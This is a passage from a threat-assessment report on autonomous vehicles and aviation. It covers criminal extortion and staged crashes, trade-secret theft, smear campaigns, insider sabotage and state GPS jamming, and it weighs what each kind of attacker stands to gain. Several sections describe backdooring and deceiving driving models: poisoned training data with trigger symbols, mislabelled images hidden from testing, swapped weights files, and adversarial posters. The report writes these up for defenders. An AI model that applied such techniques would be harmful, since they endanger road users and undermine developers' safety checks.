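Ransomware also gives the criminal something to sell, because the victim cannot easily recreate the encrypted files and the criminal has a key that restores them. But an operator can take down a doctored sign without paying anybody. An extortionist who threatened to crash an aircraft would have trouble proving that the threat was real without carrying it out, and would have little left to sell after doing so. Deaths would also bring a much larger investigation and a heavier sentence.

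Even attacks on business systems can lead to prison. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* that two members of Scattered Spider, aged 18 and 20, admitted attacking Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport, and were sentenced to years in prison. The sentences may deter others less than one would expect, because they came almost two years after the attack in August 2024, and that is a long time for a teenager to think ahead.

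Extortionists might target vehicles if they could stop a whole fleet at once and restart it after being paid. They would probably do this through the operator's servers, by locking the system that sends cars to customers. Such an attack need not affect the cars' perception.

A poisoning attack, by contrast, could give a criminal something to sell, much as ransomware does. Suppose a criminal has corrupted a developer's training data so that the model ignores pedestrians next to certain symbols. The criminal demonstrates one symbol, says there are nine more and offers to sell the list. Taking down a sign wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault is in the model, and the developer couldn't easily check whether the other nine symbols exist.

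But the criminal would first need a way to alter the training data, perhaps through a bribed employee. The developer might also be able to retrain the model from an older, clean copy of the data. Even a developer that paid would probably have to retrain, since it would have no reason to believe that the list was complete, so the list is worth much less than a decryption key.

### Staged collisions

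In a staged collision, a fraudster provokes a crash, often by braking sharply so that the car behind hits theirs, and then claims compensation from the other driver's insurer. A robotaxi may look like a good target because the large company behind it might prefer a quick settlement to bad publicity.

A crash is harder to stage with an autonomous car because its planning software usually keeps a safe distance and brakes early. Its cameras also record the fraudster's manoeuvre. As an invented example, suppose a fraudster has a 50% chance of collecting $15,000 from an ordinary driver's insurer and a 1% chance of a conviction that would cost $50,000. The attempt is worth $7,000 on average. If a robotaxi's recordings cut the chance of payment to 10% and raise the chance of conviction to 10%, the same attempt loses $3,500 on average.

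Deceiving the model could solve part of this problem. If a poster made the car brake for a nonexistent obstacle, the car would appear to be at fault in the recording. An accomplice in the back seat or in the car behind could then claim an injury. This is the only way of making money from private individuals' crashes where an evasion attack would add something that ordinary trickery does not.

This fraud still seems a difficult way to earn a few thousand dollars. The fraudster would need to make a poster that works on a commercial model without access to that model. The poster would appear in the recording, and a passenger would have to book the ride through an account. A second injury at the same spot would look suspicious, so the fraudster could not easily spread the cost of developing the poster over many claims.

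### Robbed passengers and getaway cars

A cautious driving policy makes robbery easier. A robber can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. The car detects a person and waits, as its designers intended, whereas a frightened human driver might reverse or drive around. Deceiving the model would be counterproductive, since the robber needs the car to detect the person in its path.

A robber who blocked the car would still have to get through its doors, in front of several cameras, to take whatever the passenger is carrying. Robbing a pedestrian on a dark street could also yield a phone, without the cameras. This suggests that operators should concentrate on how quickly remote staff notice a blocked car and what they allow it to do next.

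Cameras deter criminals only if police can use the recordings. *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo* (Hughes, 2026) recounts how a burglar took a Waymo robotaxi to a yoga studio in San Francisco in January 2026, stole an armful of men's shorts and left in the same car. The car had 29 cameras and the ride was tied to an account, yet police had made no arrest nearly six months later. TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026) explains that the account did not lead police to the burglar, and that by the time they filed a warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the video from inside the car. Waymo still had video of the street, but the faces were blurred to protect privacy.

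The burglar was probably lucky, because a faster warrant might have secured the interior video, although a face covering would have prevented identification anyway. In a similar case in Los Angeles in 2025, a suspect got into a Waymo after a robbery, but the car was a poor means of escape because it pulled over when police turned on their emergency lights.

Bonk (2026), in *Police have yet to catch a thief who used a Waymo*, notes that the San Francisco theft was not the first to involve a robotaxi, but the detective on the case called such use highly unusual. In both cases, the suspect used the car as an ordinary taxi and did not need to deceive its software. Operators could make such thefts rarer by keeping interior video for longer, though this would somewhat reduce every other passenger's privacy.

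### What criminals add to the threat model

The 10,000 electronic thefts in Victoria, the £1.9 billion stoppage at a carmaker and the weekend of cancelled flights came from attacks on locks, office networks and check-in desks, not on machine learning in vehicles or aviation. They support spending on better keys, backups and help-desk procedures, but they don't show how often anyone deceives a driving model.

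Crime statistics could also miss such a deception if it happened. A fraudulent injury claim would look like any other claim, and an operator might settle it without finding the poster. The public had the wrong suspects for Britain's costliest cyberattack for about ten months, so a $15,000 fraud could easily go unnoticed. A lack of reports would be stronger evidence that nobody had carried out extortion against a whole fleet, because thousands of stranded passengers would notice.

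The table separates the criminal goals that a defender should plan for now from those that depend on further conditions.

| Criminal goal | Who pays | Would deceiving a model help? | When to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing cars or parts | Buyers of stolen goods | No | Now |
| Extortion through business systems | The company | No | Now |
| Robbing passengers or using a robotaxi to get away | The victim of the theft | No | Now, for robotaxi operators |
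| Ordinary staged collisions | The operator or its insurer | No | Now, for robotaxi operators |
| Staged collisions that deceive perception | The operator or its insurer | Yes | If one trick works repeatedly and the recordings do not expose it |
| Extortion through poisoned training data | The developer | Yes | If outsiders can alter the data and the developer cannot cheaply retrain |
| Stealing cargo from driverless trucks | Buyers of stolen goods | Possibly | If valuable loads travel with nobody aboard and help is far away |

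Driverless freight deserves the most attention among the conditional cases, because a single load can be worth far more than a passenger's phone. Thieves could stop a truck without knowing anything about its software by parking a car across the road, but the operator would probably see the blockage and call the police. If the truck instead misread the scene and pulled off the road as though for a routine closure, the thieves might have longer to unload it. They would gain even more if they could choose its destination, as in a 2026 route-hijacking experiment. An operator can estimate whether this is worth defending against by comparing how long it takes to unload a truck with how long it takes for someone to arrive.

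## Assessing rival companies and insiders

A company can profit from harming a competitor by selling more afterwards, whereas a criminal has to find somebody who will pay. The company might copy the competitor's technology, discredit its vehicles in public or sabotage them. A company that copies a driving model has no reason to want the original to fail. One that wants to discredit a vehicle needs the public to see its flaws, while a saboteur needs to hide what caused the failure.

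Rival companies have skilled engineers and plenty of money, but they usually lack access to a competitor's files and machines. Most of the cases below therefore also involve an insider, someone whose job provides that access.

### Copying a competitor's technology

In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a star engineer at what is now Waymo, downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a company that Uber bought in August 2016 for about $680 million. In the lawsuit that followed, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Judge Alsup (2017) found that Levandowski had told a colleague he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar. Uber probably knew, or should have known, that he had the files.

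Waymo had more trouble showing that Uber used the files. Searches of Uber's servers found none of them, although the two sides disputed whether the searches were thorough enough. Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets, and Alsup wrote that few of them had turned up in Uber's technology. Uber settled four days into the trial in 2018. The public broadcaster APR (2018) reported that Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and cited a source who said Waymo had originally asked for $1 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Uber's chief executive still said he did not believe any secrets had reached the company.

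Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of theft and admitted he had meant to benefit himself and Uber. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* puts his fine and restitution at about $850,000. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his 18-month sentence. The criminal penalty looks small beside a $680 million sale, although Uber was also paying for a team of engineers. Arbitrators imposed a far larger civil penalty, ordering him to pay Google $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy.

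A later case involved software closer to perception. The French parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Nvidia were both working on parking systems for Mercedes-Benz when a Valeo engineer moved to Nvidia in 2021 and took source code with him. Valeo employees recognised their own code during a video conference, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). German police later found Valeo documents pinned to the walls of his workspace, and a German court convicted him in 2023.

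Nvidia said that it had removed all of his contributions from its software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025) left a jury to decide whether that was true. Valeo's evidence was circumstantial. For example, Nvidia's parking software went from "disaster" failures in March 2023 to much better results in June. The companies settled on undisclosed terms in December 2025, before a jury heard the case.

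Engineers have also taken files from Apple, which spent years developing a self-driving car. One of them, Zhang Xiaolang, received 120 days in prison for taking a circuit-board document while preparing to join a Chinese electric-car startup, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* describes an indictment alleging that another engineer, Weibao Wang, took the entire source code of Apple's autonomy project. He had accepted a job with a Chinese company's American subsidiary more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. He flew to China the night agents searched his home, so no court has tested the charges.

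In all these cases the engineer was changing jobs and stood to gain personally from arriving with something useful, whether or not the new employer had asked for it. Defenders should therefore pay most attention to what people download in the weeks before they resign or, as in Wang's case, in the months after they privately decide to.

Stolen material can lose its value quickly. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a dispute between two developers of driverless trucks, CreateAI and Bot Auto. CreateAI wanted to protect its methods for labelling road images, which it had used to train several convolutional networks, an older kind of model that needed a lot of hand-labelled data. Bot Auto used a single transformer, a newer kind that can learn much more from unlabelled recordings. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court accepted that CreateAI's labelling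 rules were of little use to such a system. A former CreateAI chief executive called the two technologies "intrinsically incompatible", but he now works for Bot Auto and had an interest in saying so. The court was deciding only on a temporary injunction, and it had other grounds for refusing one.

### When a state copies for its industry

Aircraft engines change more slowly than driving software, so a stolen engine design stays useful for longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage* describes how Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, worked with the country's aviation organisations to obtain foreign technology. He and his colleagues invited aviation employees to give talks at Chinese universities, paid their expenses, and copied data from the computers in their hotel rooms while they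 were at dinner.

Xu particularly wanted the composite fan module of GE Aviation's engines, which no other company had managed to duplicate. The FBI took over a GE employee's correspondence with him, and Belgian police arrested him in 2018 when he came to meet the employee. He had also recruited insiders at a French engine maker's plant in China. In 2013 one of them put malware on a visiting French colleague's computer to get into the company's network in France.

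That malware is a reminder that access obtained for copying can serve for sabotage too. But the evidence at trial pointed to spying, and a state that wants to build a competing engine gains more from a quiet intrusion than from a damaged factory. (Spying through the connected vehicles themselves is a different problem, because the spy then wants the driver's data and not the manufacturer's.)

Stolen driving software could also help a later attacker, if the thief loses control of the files or sells them.

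### Discrediting a competitor

Chinese carmakers have complained for years about "black PR", meaning paid campaigns of hostile posts. When Li Auto launched the MEGA, an electric people carrier, in March 2024, unflattering doctored images spread across social media. Its reputation fell sharply and customers cancelled orders within 72 hours, according to ChinaEVHome's *Car Owners Under Fierce Attack, Li Auto and NIO Respond* (2025).

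The authorities began a joint crackdown in September 2025. ChinaEVHome's *CCTV Uncovers Disinformation and Paid Smear Campaigns in China’s NEV Industry* (2026) reports that by the end of January they had handled more than 28,000 complaints from carmakers, removed over 111,300 posts and banned or closed 3,612 accounts. In a separate case, police in the city of Yantai arrested 12 people and closed more than 8,000 accounts after Xiaomi, Li Auto and Huawei's car alliance reported a surge of hostile articles. Deep News' *Xiaomi, Huawei, and Li Auto Report Cases* (2025) adds that the police seized over a million yuan.

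These cases show that the campaigns exist, but not that rival carmakers pay for them. In March 2026, Shanghai police arrested two people who had used AI to rewrite and publish more than 700,000 false items about carmakers. They made a little over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan (less than two US cents) per item, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). They said they wanted income from web traffic. Internet Info Agency also reported that in April the police were still investigating whether any companies were behind them.

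NIO's founder, William Li, gave a far higher figure, saying that unknown sponsors were spending 30 to 50 million yuan a month on online campaigns against his company, according to EVMagz. Even 30 million yuan is 375 times what the Shanghai pair made in total. Either much larger operations remain undiscovered or the estimate is too high, and Li has an interest in presenting criticism as paid. The chief executive of Li Auto has gone further and accused a Japanese carmaker of hiring online accounts to attack the company. Dongfeng Nissan, a Japanese-Chinese joint venture, responded that it had always followed industry standards, Internet Info Agency reports.

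Defenders can also mistake genuine complaints for attacks. Some of the criticism of Xiaomi concerns real safety problems, as Gizchina's *How China's "Black Traffic" Industry Targeted Xiaomi* points out, and the count of removed posts probably includes some from customers with a real grievance.

Posting lies costs little, and a large company can bear the penalties. VOI's *China Cracks Down on Online Defamation Network* mentions two awards of about 2 million yuan each (roughly $280,000). A few thousand sales lost to a smear would cost a carmaker far more.

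An evasion attack could make a smear more convincing. A rival company's engineers could buy the target's car, try a hundred altered signs on a private road, film the one that worked and release the film anonymously. They would need only the video, so they would not have to find a victim, cause a crash or make the attack work reliably. That removes most of the difficulties that made the sign attack so unprofitable for an extortionist.

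Nobody has shown that a carmaker has done this, but public demonstrations suggest the effect it could have. In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober showed a Tesla on Autopilot driving through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A car with a Luminar lidar stopped in front of the wall. Rober denied that Luminar had paid him, and testing a car in public isn't improper, but the video was excellent publicity for lidar. A defender who wants to include this kind of attack in the threat model should ask whether the company could show, within a day or so, how its car behaves in the same scene without the trick.

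### Would sabotage pay?

Suppose a city's robotaxis provide 100 rides an hour, 60 from the target company and 20 from a rival. (All the figures are invented.) The rival secretly causes one of the target's cars to crash. A tenth of the target's customers leave, which is six rides an hour, and a third of those go to the rival, which gains two. But the crash also frightens people away from robotaxis in general. If demand falls by a tenth, the rival loses two of its original 20 rides, which cancels its gain, and the people responsible still risk prison.

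The result depends on how far the fear spreads, and on how many customers the target loses.

| What happens after the crash | Rides gained from the target | Own rides lost to fear | Net change for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the target's customers leave, general demand falls by 10% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A tenth leave, general demand falls by 2% | 2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| A regulator suspends the target, general demand falls by 10% | 20 | 2 | +18 |

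Two real accidents give some idea of which row is closest to reality. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. Toyota paused its own tests on public roads. This supports the assumption that fear spreads, but a Tesla driver using Autopilot also died that March, so the Uber crash may not account for the whole rise. The surveys also measured attitudes rather than lost rides, since hardly anyone could book a robotaxi yet.

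The second accident, by contrast, hurt the company involved much more than its rival Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. AAA's figure barely changed, from 68% in early 2023 to 66% in early 2024, and Waymo's paid rides doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a week between May and August 2024. Most of this growth probably came from adding cars and opening the service to more people, but a general collapse in demand would have prevented it.

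So the 10% fall in the example may be too pessimistic for a city where people already know the rival's cars. The Cruise accident also suggests that a saboteur would profit mainly by getting the target suspended, which is hard to arrange from outside. California's regulator said it suspended Cruise partly because the company had withheld video of the dragging, and a saboteur can't count on the target to do the same. The rival would also need enough spare cars to serve the new customers.

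The legal risk of sabotage can also outweigh the gain. If suspending the target would add $1 billion to the value of a rival worth $10 billion, a 10% chance of an exposure that ruined the rival would cancel the gain. The managers who gave the order would face prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders. An engineer who copies files, however, can expect a better job. This difference may be the main reason why copying is common and sabotage is not.

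A taxi company without robotaxis would gain from an attack on a robotaxi operator, because some customers would leave that operator and others would become afraid of robotaxis altogether. However, it can pursue the same end legally by lobbying for stricter rules on robotaxis.

No publicly known court case or official investigation appears to have proved that one maker of cars, robotaxis or aircraft sabotaged another's vehicles. This is weaker evidence against such sabotage than it sounds, because misconduct may come to light only by accident. Valeo discovered the theft of its code through a slip in a video call, and Waymo's suspicions grew after a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee an email about Uber's circuit board. A saboteur might avoid such mistakes, and the target could well conclude that its own software had failed, repair it and say little. A single act could therefore stay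 secret, but a long campaign would probably be discovered, because a crash that injures somebody usually brings in investigators, who have recordings from many cameras, and a plot needs several people to keep quiet for years.

### Insiders with their own reasons

In July 2019 an American Airlines mechanic in Miami disabled an air data module, which gives the pilots speed and other flight data, on an airliner carrying 150 people. The crew saw an error message and abandoned the take-off. The mechanic told investigators that stalled contract talks between his union and the airline had cost him money, and that he had hoped to earn overtime on the repair. He said he had not meant to hurt anyone. A court sentenced him to just over three years in prison.

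It is hard to see how the overtime could have justified the risk. If it was worth $1,000 and three years in prison would cost him $240,000 in wages (both invented figures), the plan made sense only if he put the chance of conviction below about 0.4%, yet airport cameras had recorded him at the aircraft. But the attack took almost no effort, since his job put him near the aircraft with tools. Access can make an attack so easy that an angry person tries it without thinking much about the consequences. A defender who considers only insiders who would profit will miss such people.

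An accusation of sabotage also doesn't prove that it happened. In June 2018 Elon Musk emailed Tesla's staff that an employee had changed the code of its manufacturing software and sent data to outsiders, apparently because he had not received a promotion. Musk also listed rival carmakers among those who wanted Tesla to fail. Tesla then sued Martin Tripp, a technician at its Nevada factory, who said he was a whistleblower and had told a journalist about waste and damaged batteries. In 2020 he agreed to pay Tesla $400,000. The lawsuit was mainly about the information he had taken and passed on, and no evidence of a rival's involvement became public.

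Outsiders can also try to buy an insider. In 2020 a Russian visitor, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee of the same factory $1 million to install malware, so that his associates could steal data and extort money from Tesla. The employee told the company, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty. His offer was twice the $500,000 top prize for hacking Autopilot at the 2026 contest. This suggests that criminals may value a willing employee more than a very good exploit, although they did not have to pay the $1 million and may never have intended to.

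The GE and Tesla plots failed because someone at the company or the FBI learned of the approach in time. Successful recruitment is less likely to become public, so we can infer little from these cases about how many employees would refuse.

### What an insider could do to a model

An outsider can influence training data only through what the cars record. Someone who puts yellow stickers on stop signs along a robotaxi's route may get pictures of those signs into the next training set. But the company's labellers will still mark them as stop signs, and the model will probably become better at recognising stop signs with stickers.

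An insider, such as a contractor who labels the pictures, can change the label itself. Mislabelling 1,000 pictures in a million may add no more errors than the labellers ordinarily make. An engineer with more access could remove such pictures from the test set, so the fault does not show up before release. Or the engineer could leave the training data unchanged, briefly retrain the finished model on altered pictures, and replace the approved weights file with the new one. The company's next update would then carry the fault to every car.

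A resentful employee has simpler ways to do harm than planting a hidden fault, such as deleting data or leaking documents. A fault that appears months later suits someone who wants to avoid suspicion or is being paid by an outsider. No employee is known to have corrupted a driving model, but in 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its research models. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan. According to press reports, the intern was unhappy about how the company shared out its computing power.

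## Assessing states that jam or falsify satellite navigation

A state that interferes with satellite navigation hardly has to hide it, whereas a company that sabotaged a competitor's vehicles would have to keep it secret for years. Russia's neighbours have located transmitters on Russian territory that disturb tens of thousands of flights a month, and diplomatic protests have not stopped the interference. States have left more evidence of deliberate interference with systems that aircraft rely on than any other kind of attacker.

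These attacks target a radio signal rather than a learned model, but they show how states behave when they can cheaply interfere with aircraft from hundreds of kilometres away.

### What happens in the cockpit

Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach an aircraft. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden measured the interference in their region and gave the results to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) lists genuine signals at −160 to −130 dBm and interference at −120 to −80 dBm, on a scale where each increase of 10 means ten times the power. The interference was therefore 10 to 100,000 times as strong as the strongest genuine signal.

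When an aircraft loses GPS to jamming, the flight computer navigates with its other sources. An airliner's inertial system measures each turn and acceleration and calculates the position from them, with an error that can grow by about two nautical miles an hour. The computer can correct this drift using radio beacons on the ground. Most large airports have an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft down to the runway with radio beams. Controllers can follow an aircraft on radar and give the crew headings by voice.

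Jamming is more disruptive where these fallbacks are missing. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, had to turn back because the airport's approaches depended on GPS. The airline suspended the route for a month while the airport introduced an approach that didn't.

Spoofing can also cause false terrain warnings. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map, so a false position can set off a "pull up" warning over flat ground or open sea. Crews who have heard several false warnings may ignore a real one or switch the system off.

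GPS also sets an aircraft's clocks. In 2024 the security researcher Ken Munro described an airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years during spoofing. The aircraft lost its encrypted digital communications, and the airline grounded it for weeks while engineers reset its systems.

On some aircraft, the inertial sensors take corrections from GPS and can absorb the false position, so they are not always an independent fallback. The effects of spoofing may also last for the rest of the flight. The six states cite an Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam in November 2024 that encountered spoofing near Rostov and Smolensk before entering European airspace.

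### Events, flights and reports

Published figures for the scale of the problem differ greatly, mainly because their sources count different things. Eurocontrol, which coordinates Europe's air traffic, collects voluntary reports from pilots and airlines. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts signal losses in flight recordings that airlines share with it, and has published the trend jointly with EASA, the European regulator. OPSGROUP, an association of people who fly and dispatch aircraft, used ADS-B broadcasts to estimate how many flights reported impossible positions. The six states also used ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts a measure of how reliable its position is. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) summarises an ICAO regional safety report that counts events.

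| Source | Unit | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocontrol | Voluntary reports | 2018 | 4,364 |
| IATA and EASA | Signal losses in flight recordings | 2021 to 2024 | Up 220% |
| ICAO regional report, from EconoTimes | Jamming and spoofing events | January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 |
| OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | About 41,000 |
| Six states, in ICAO | Flights with any interference | April 2025 | 41,282 |

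The last two figures are almost the same by coincidence. OPSGROUP's covers spoofing worldwide, while the six states' covers jamming and spoofing in their own region. (EconoTimes attributes OPSGROUP's estimate to an ICAO workgroup, apparently by mistake.)

The 36,253 events amount to 0.77 per 1,000 flights. The six states counted interference on about 27.4% of flights in their airspace in April 2025, or 274 per 1,000, about 350 times as many. Part of the difference is real, because interference is much worse in the Baltic than on average and the two counts cover different dates. But a pilot who passes Kaliningrad every week has little reason to keep reporting the same problem, whereas the aircraft broadcasts whether or not the pilot reports. Counts based on broadcasts can also overstate the problem, because they include brief losses that made no difference to the flight.

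Trends are safest to judge within a single source. The six states' share rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and exceeded 42% in some areas. The number of flights rose from 23,438 in January 2025 to 41,282 in April. Spoofing was a small part of this where the states counted it separately. A transmitter in Rostov spoofed 293 flights in four months, causing them to report that they were circling the city.

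### What ICAO found about Russia and North Korea

ADS-B data can show where aircraft lose GPS, but not who is transmitting. To find the transmitters, the six states took bearings on the signals from several places and worked out where the bearings crossed. They found jammers or spoofers in Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. All six governments are on bad terms with Russia, so their evidence alone might not persuade everyone. But a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, also concluded in March 2025 that measurements placed the source inside Russia.

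ICAO's governing council wrote to Russia in July 2025 to ask what it had done about the interference, and received no answer within the 30 days it had allowed. ICAO says its assembly of member states condemned both Russia and North Korea in October. Russia denies jamming GPS in the region, according to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

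The attribution of the Baltic interference to Russia is strong, because it is hard to see how anyone could run powerful transmitters at several Russian sites for more than a year without the state's consent. This does not establish Russia's purpose, and the six states' legal argument allows for an innocent one. They accept that a country may deny satellite navigation for defence, but only within its own territory, and object that Russia's interference reaches theirs.

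North Korea has been interfering with satellite navigation for longer. ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) lists council decisions from 2012, 2016, 2024 and 2025 about its interference, and states that the latest interference had continued since 2 October 2024. North Korea did not answer ICAO's letter either. It has accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang on 3, 9 and 10 October 2024. The interference began before those flights, so they cannot have prompted it, but fear of more flights might help explain why it continued.

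### The North Sea, 9 November 2026

Just after 6 p.m. Dutch time on 9 November 2026, aircraft hundreds of kilometres apart lost GPS almost simultaneously over the southern North Sea, the Netherlands, eastern England and north-western Germany. The signal returned 19 minutes later. Militarnyi's *GPS Jamming Linked to a Russian Ship Disrupted 140 Flights* (2026) gives a total of about 140 aircraft, with up to 92 affected at once. The eighteenth version of the analysis behind the story, HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, gives about 80. The higher figure may come from an earlier version that used a looser definition of a lost signal.

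Only seven aircraft had navigation problems while landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and controllers guided them down safely. A KLM crew reported that both of its GPS systems had failed (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack*). The figure given for the same 19 minutes can therefore be 7, 80 or 140.

GPSJAM, a public map that many journalists use, showed nothing unusual for that day. It colours each area by the share of aircraft with poor GPS over 24 hours, and the incident lasted only 19 minutes, or 1.3% of a day. Anyone who relies on daily maps will miss short incidents like this one.

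The case against Russia rests mainly on location. HEXBIRD places the source at sea level, north of the Dutch island of Texel. Gore-Langton reports that six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, three of them sailing as an arms convoy with a naval escort. Two British experts suspected a military source. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, thought a specialised military platform was most likely, and James Droxford, a former naval intelligence officer, had almost no doubt that it was the Russian warship.

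The location is not conclusive evidence of who was jamming. *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026) puts the warship at the epicentre, but Militarnyi reports that the convoy was outside the most likely zone in HEXBIRD's main model. The researchers said that their data could not reliably identify who was jamming, or why. Ships from NATO countries were also watching the convoy, and warships of many navies carry jamming equipment. A NATO crew would have had little reason to black out GPS around Schiphol, but location alone cannot rule that out.

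Some commentators also treat the incident as the first so far west, which would make it a notable escalation. However, Gore-Langton describes it as the second large-scale jamming of Dutch airspace in 2026. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) makes the strongest claim, calling the incident a Russian attack on NATO countries. RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has a reason to present the threat as serious.

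*Англичанка вновь винит Россию в своих бедах. На этот раз — с GPS* (2026) is a translation of a British newspaper article published by InoSMI, which belongs to a Russian state media group. InoSMI's editors inserted notes saying that Russia had nothing to do with the incident and that Britain had provided no evidence. The second point is partly fair, since the British government declined to comment. The Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure opened an investigation. A Russian warship is the leading suspect for now, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for the transmitters in Kaliningrad.

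Suspicion of Russia can also go beyond the evidence. In August 2025 officials said that Russian jamming had forced the European Commission president's aircraft to land in Bulgaria without GPS, but the tracking service Flightradar24 found that the aircraft had reported good GPS quality for the whole flight.

### Stockholm, two weeks later

From 21 to 23 November, aircraft experienced unusually heavy interference over eastern Sweden, the Åland islands and the areas around Helsinki and Tallinn. Flightradar24 estimated that it affected 40 to 50% of flights to and from Stockholm's Arlanda airport.

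Two Swedish authorities described that weekend's GPS jamming differently. Andersen (2026), in *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden*, quotes the air navigation service as saying that the disturbances were over Finnish airspace and that Arlanda had no problems. The transport agency called the incident serious, and an official there said it was probably the first time the agency had seen so much jamming for so long. Both could be right if aircraft lost GPS on the way to Arlanda and landed there without it.

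Neither authority named a culprit. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports that the transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm, but wanted concrete evidence before blaming a state. Johannes Riber, a Danish naval officer and researcher, pointed mainly to Russia and thought it might be demonstrating its strength to Sweden and its neighbours. An analyst cited in Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) traced the interference to a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker. That would explain why the affected area was different from usual, but the ship's flag is unknown because its tracker was off.

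### What the people transmitting might want

A state may jam satellite navigation to protect something from drones and missiles that rely on it. It may also want to frighten or pressure another country without starting a war, test its equipment, or find out how quickly others notice and respond. The jamming would leave somewhat different traces depending on its purpose.

| Purpose | Where | When | For how long |
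|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Around a base, refinery, city or convoy | During raids, or when one seems likely | As long as the danger lasts |
| Coercion | Wherever civilians will notice most | Around a dispute, with a hint of what would end it | Until the other side gives way or the cost rises |
| Testing | Near an exercise, or near foreign forces worth observing | When the right people are watching | Briefly, perhaps repeated with changes |

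As a motive, protection against drones best fits the persistent interference around St Petersburg, a region where Ukrainian drones have attacked targets since early 2024. It fits Kaliningrad less well, because a Ukrainian drone would have to cross NATO territory to get there. The forces in Kaliningrad may be preparing or practising for a war with their neighbours, or may not mind annoying them.

The 19 minutes of GPS jamming over the North Sea look more like a test or a reaction to something specific than general protection for the convoy. A convoy that needed general protection would presumably have needed it for the rest of the voyage too. Droxford suggested that the warship was trying to hinder Western surveillance. Jamming GPS could disturb a drone sent to look at the ship, though it wouldn't hide the ship from radar or cameras.

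Coercion explains the incident less well, because the story reached the Dutch press only six days later and nobody made a demand. A threat works poorly if the people threatened don't know about it or don't know what they should do to end it. However, Peter Wijninga, a Dutch defence expert, said that the incident fitted a pattern of hybrid warfare meant to spread fear and confusion.

Drones attacked a Russian cargo ship, the *Sparta II*, and set it on fire in the Gulf of Finland on the same weekend as the Stockholm interference, which might explain the jamming. If the jamming began just after the attack, protecting other Russian ships would be a good explanation. If it began a day earlier, an exercise or a demonstration would be more plausible, unless Russia expected the attack. The Swedish air navigation service says interference in the Baltic occurs particularly during large military exercises,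 so an investigator would also want the exercise calendar.

The purposes can also coexist. An officer who jams to protect an oil terminal may also welcome the trouble it causes Swedish airlines, and a map of the interference would not show that.

### Why jamming aimed at drones reaches airliners

Radio at these frequencies travels roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits its reach. The maximum distance in kilometres between a transmitter and a receiver is about

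4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are their heights in metres. A jammer 20 metres above the sea can reach a drone at 100 metres from about 60 km away. It can reach an airliner at 11,000 metres from about 450 km.

The jamming signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at 450 km it is about 56 times weaker than at 60 km. If it is 1,000 times as strong as the genuine signal at the drone, it is still about 18 times as strong at the airliner. The airliner's body blocks some of the jamming because the GPS antenna is on the roof. Even so, a crew that wants to stop low-flying drones at a useful distance can easily disturb airliners in several countries, while people on the nearest coast notice nothing. This is collateral interference, meaning harm to a system that the attacker did not target.

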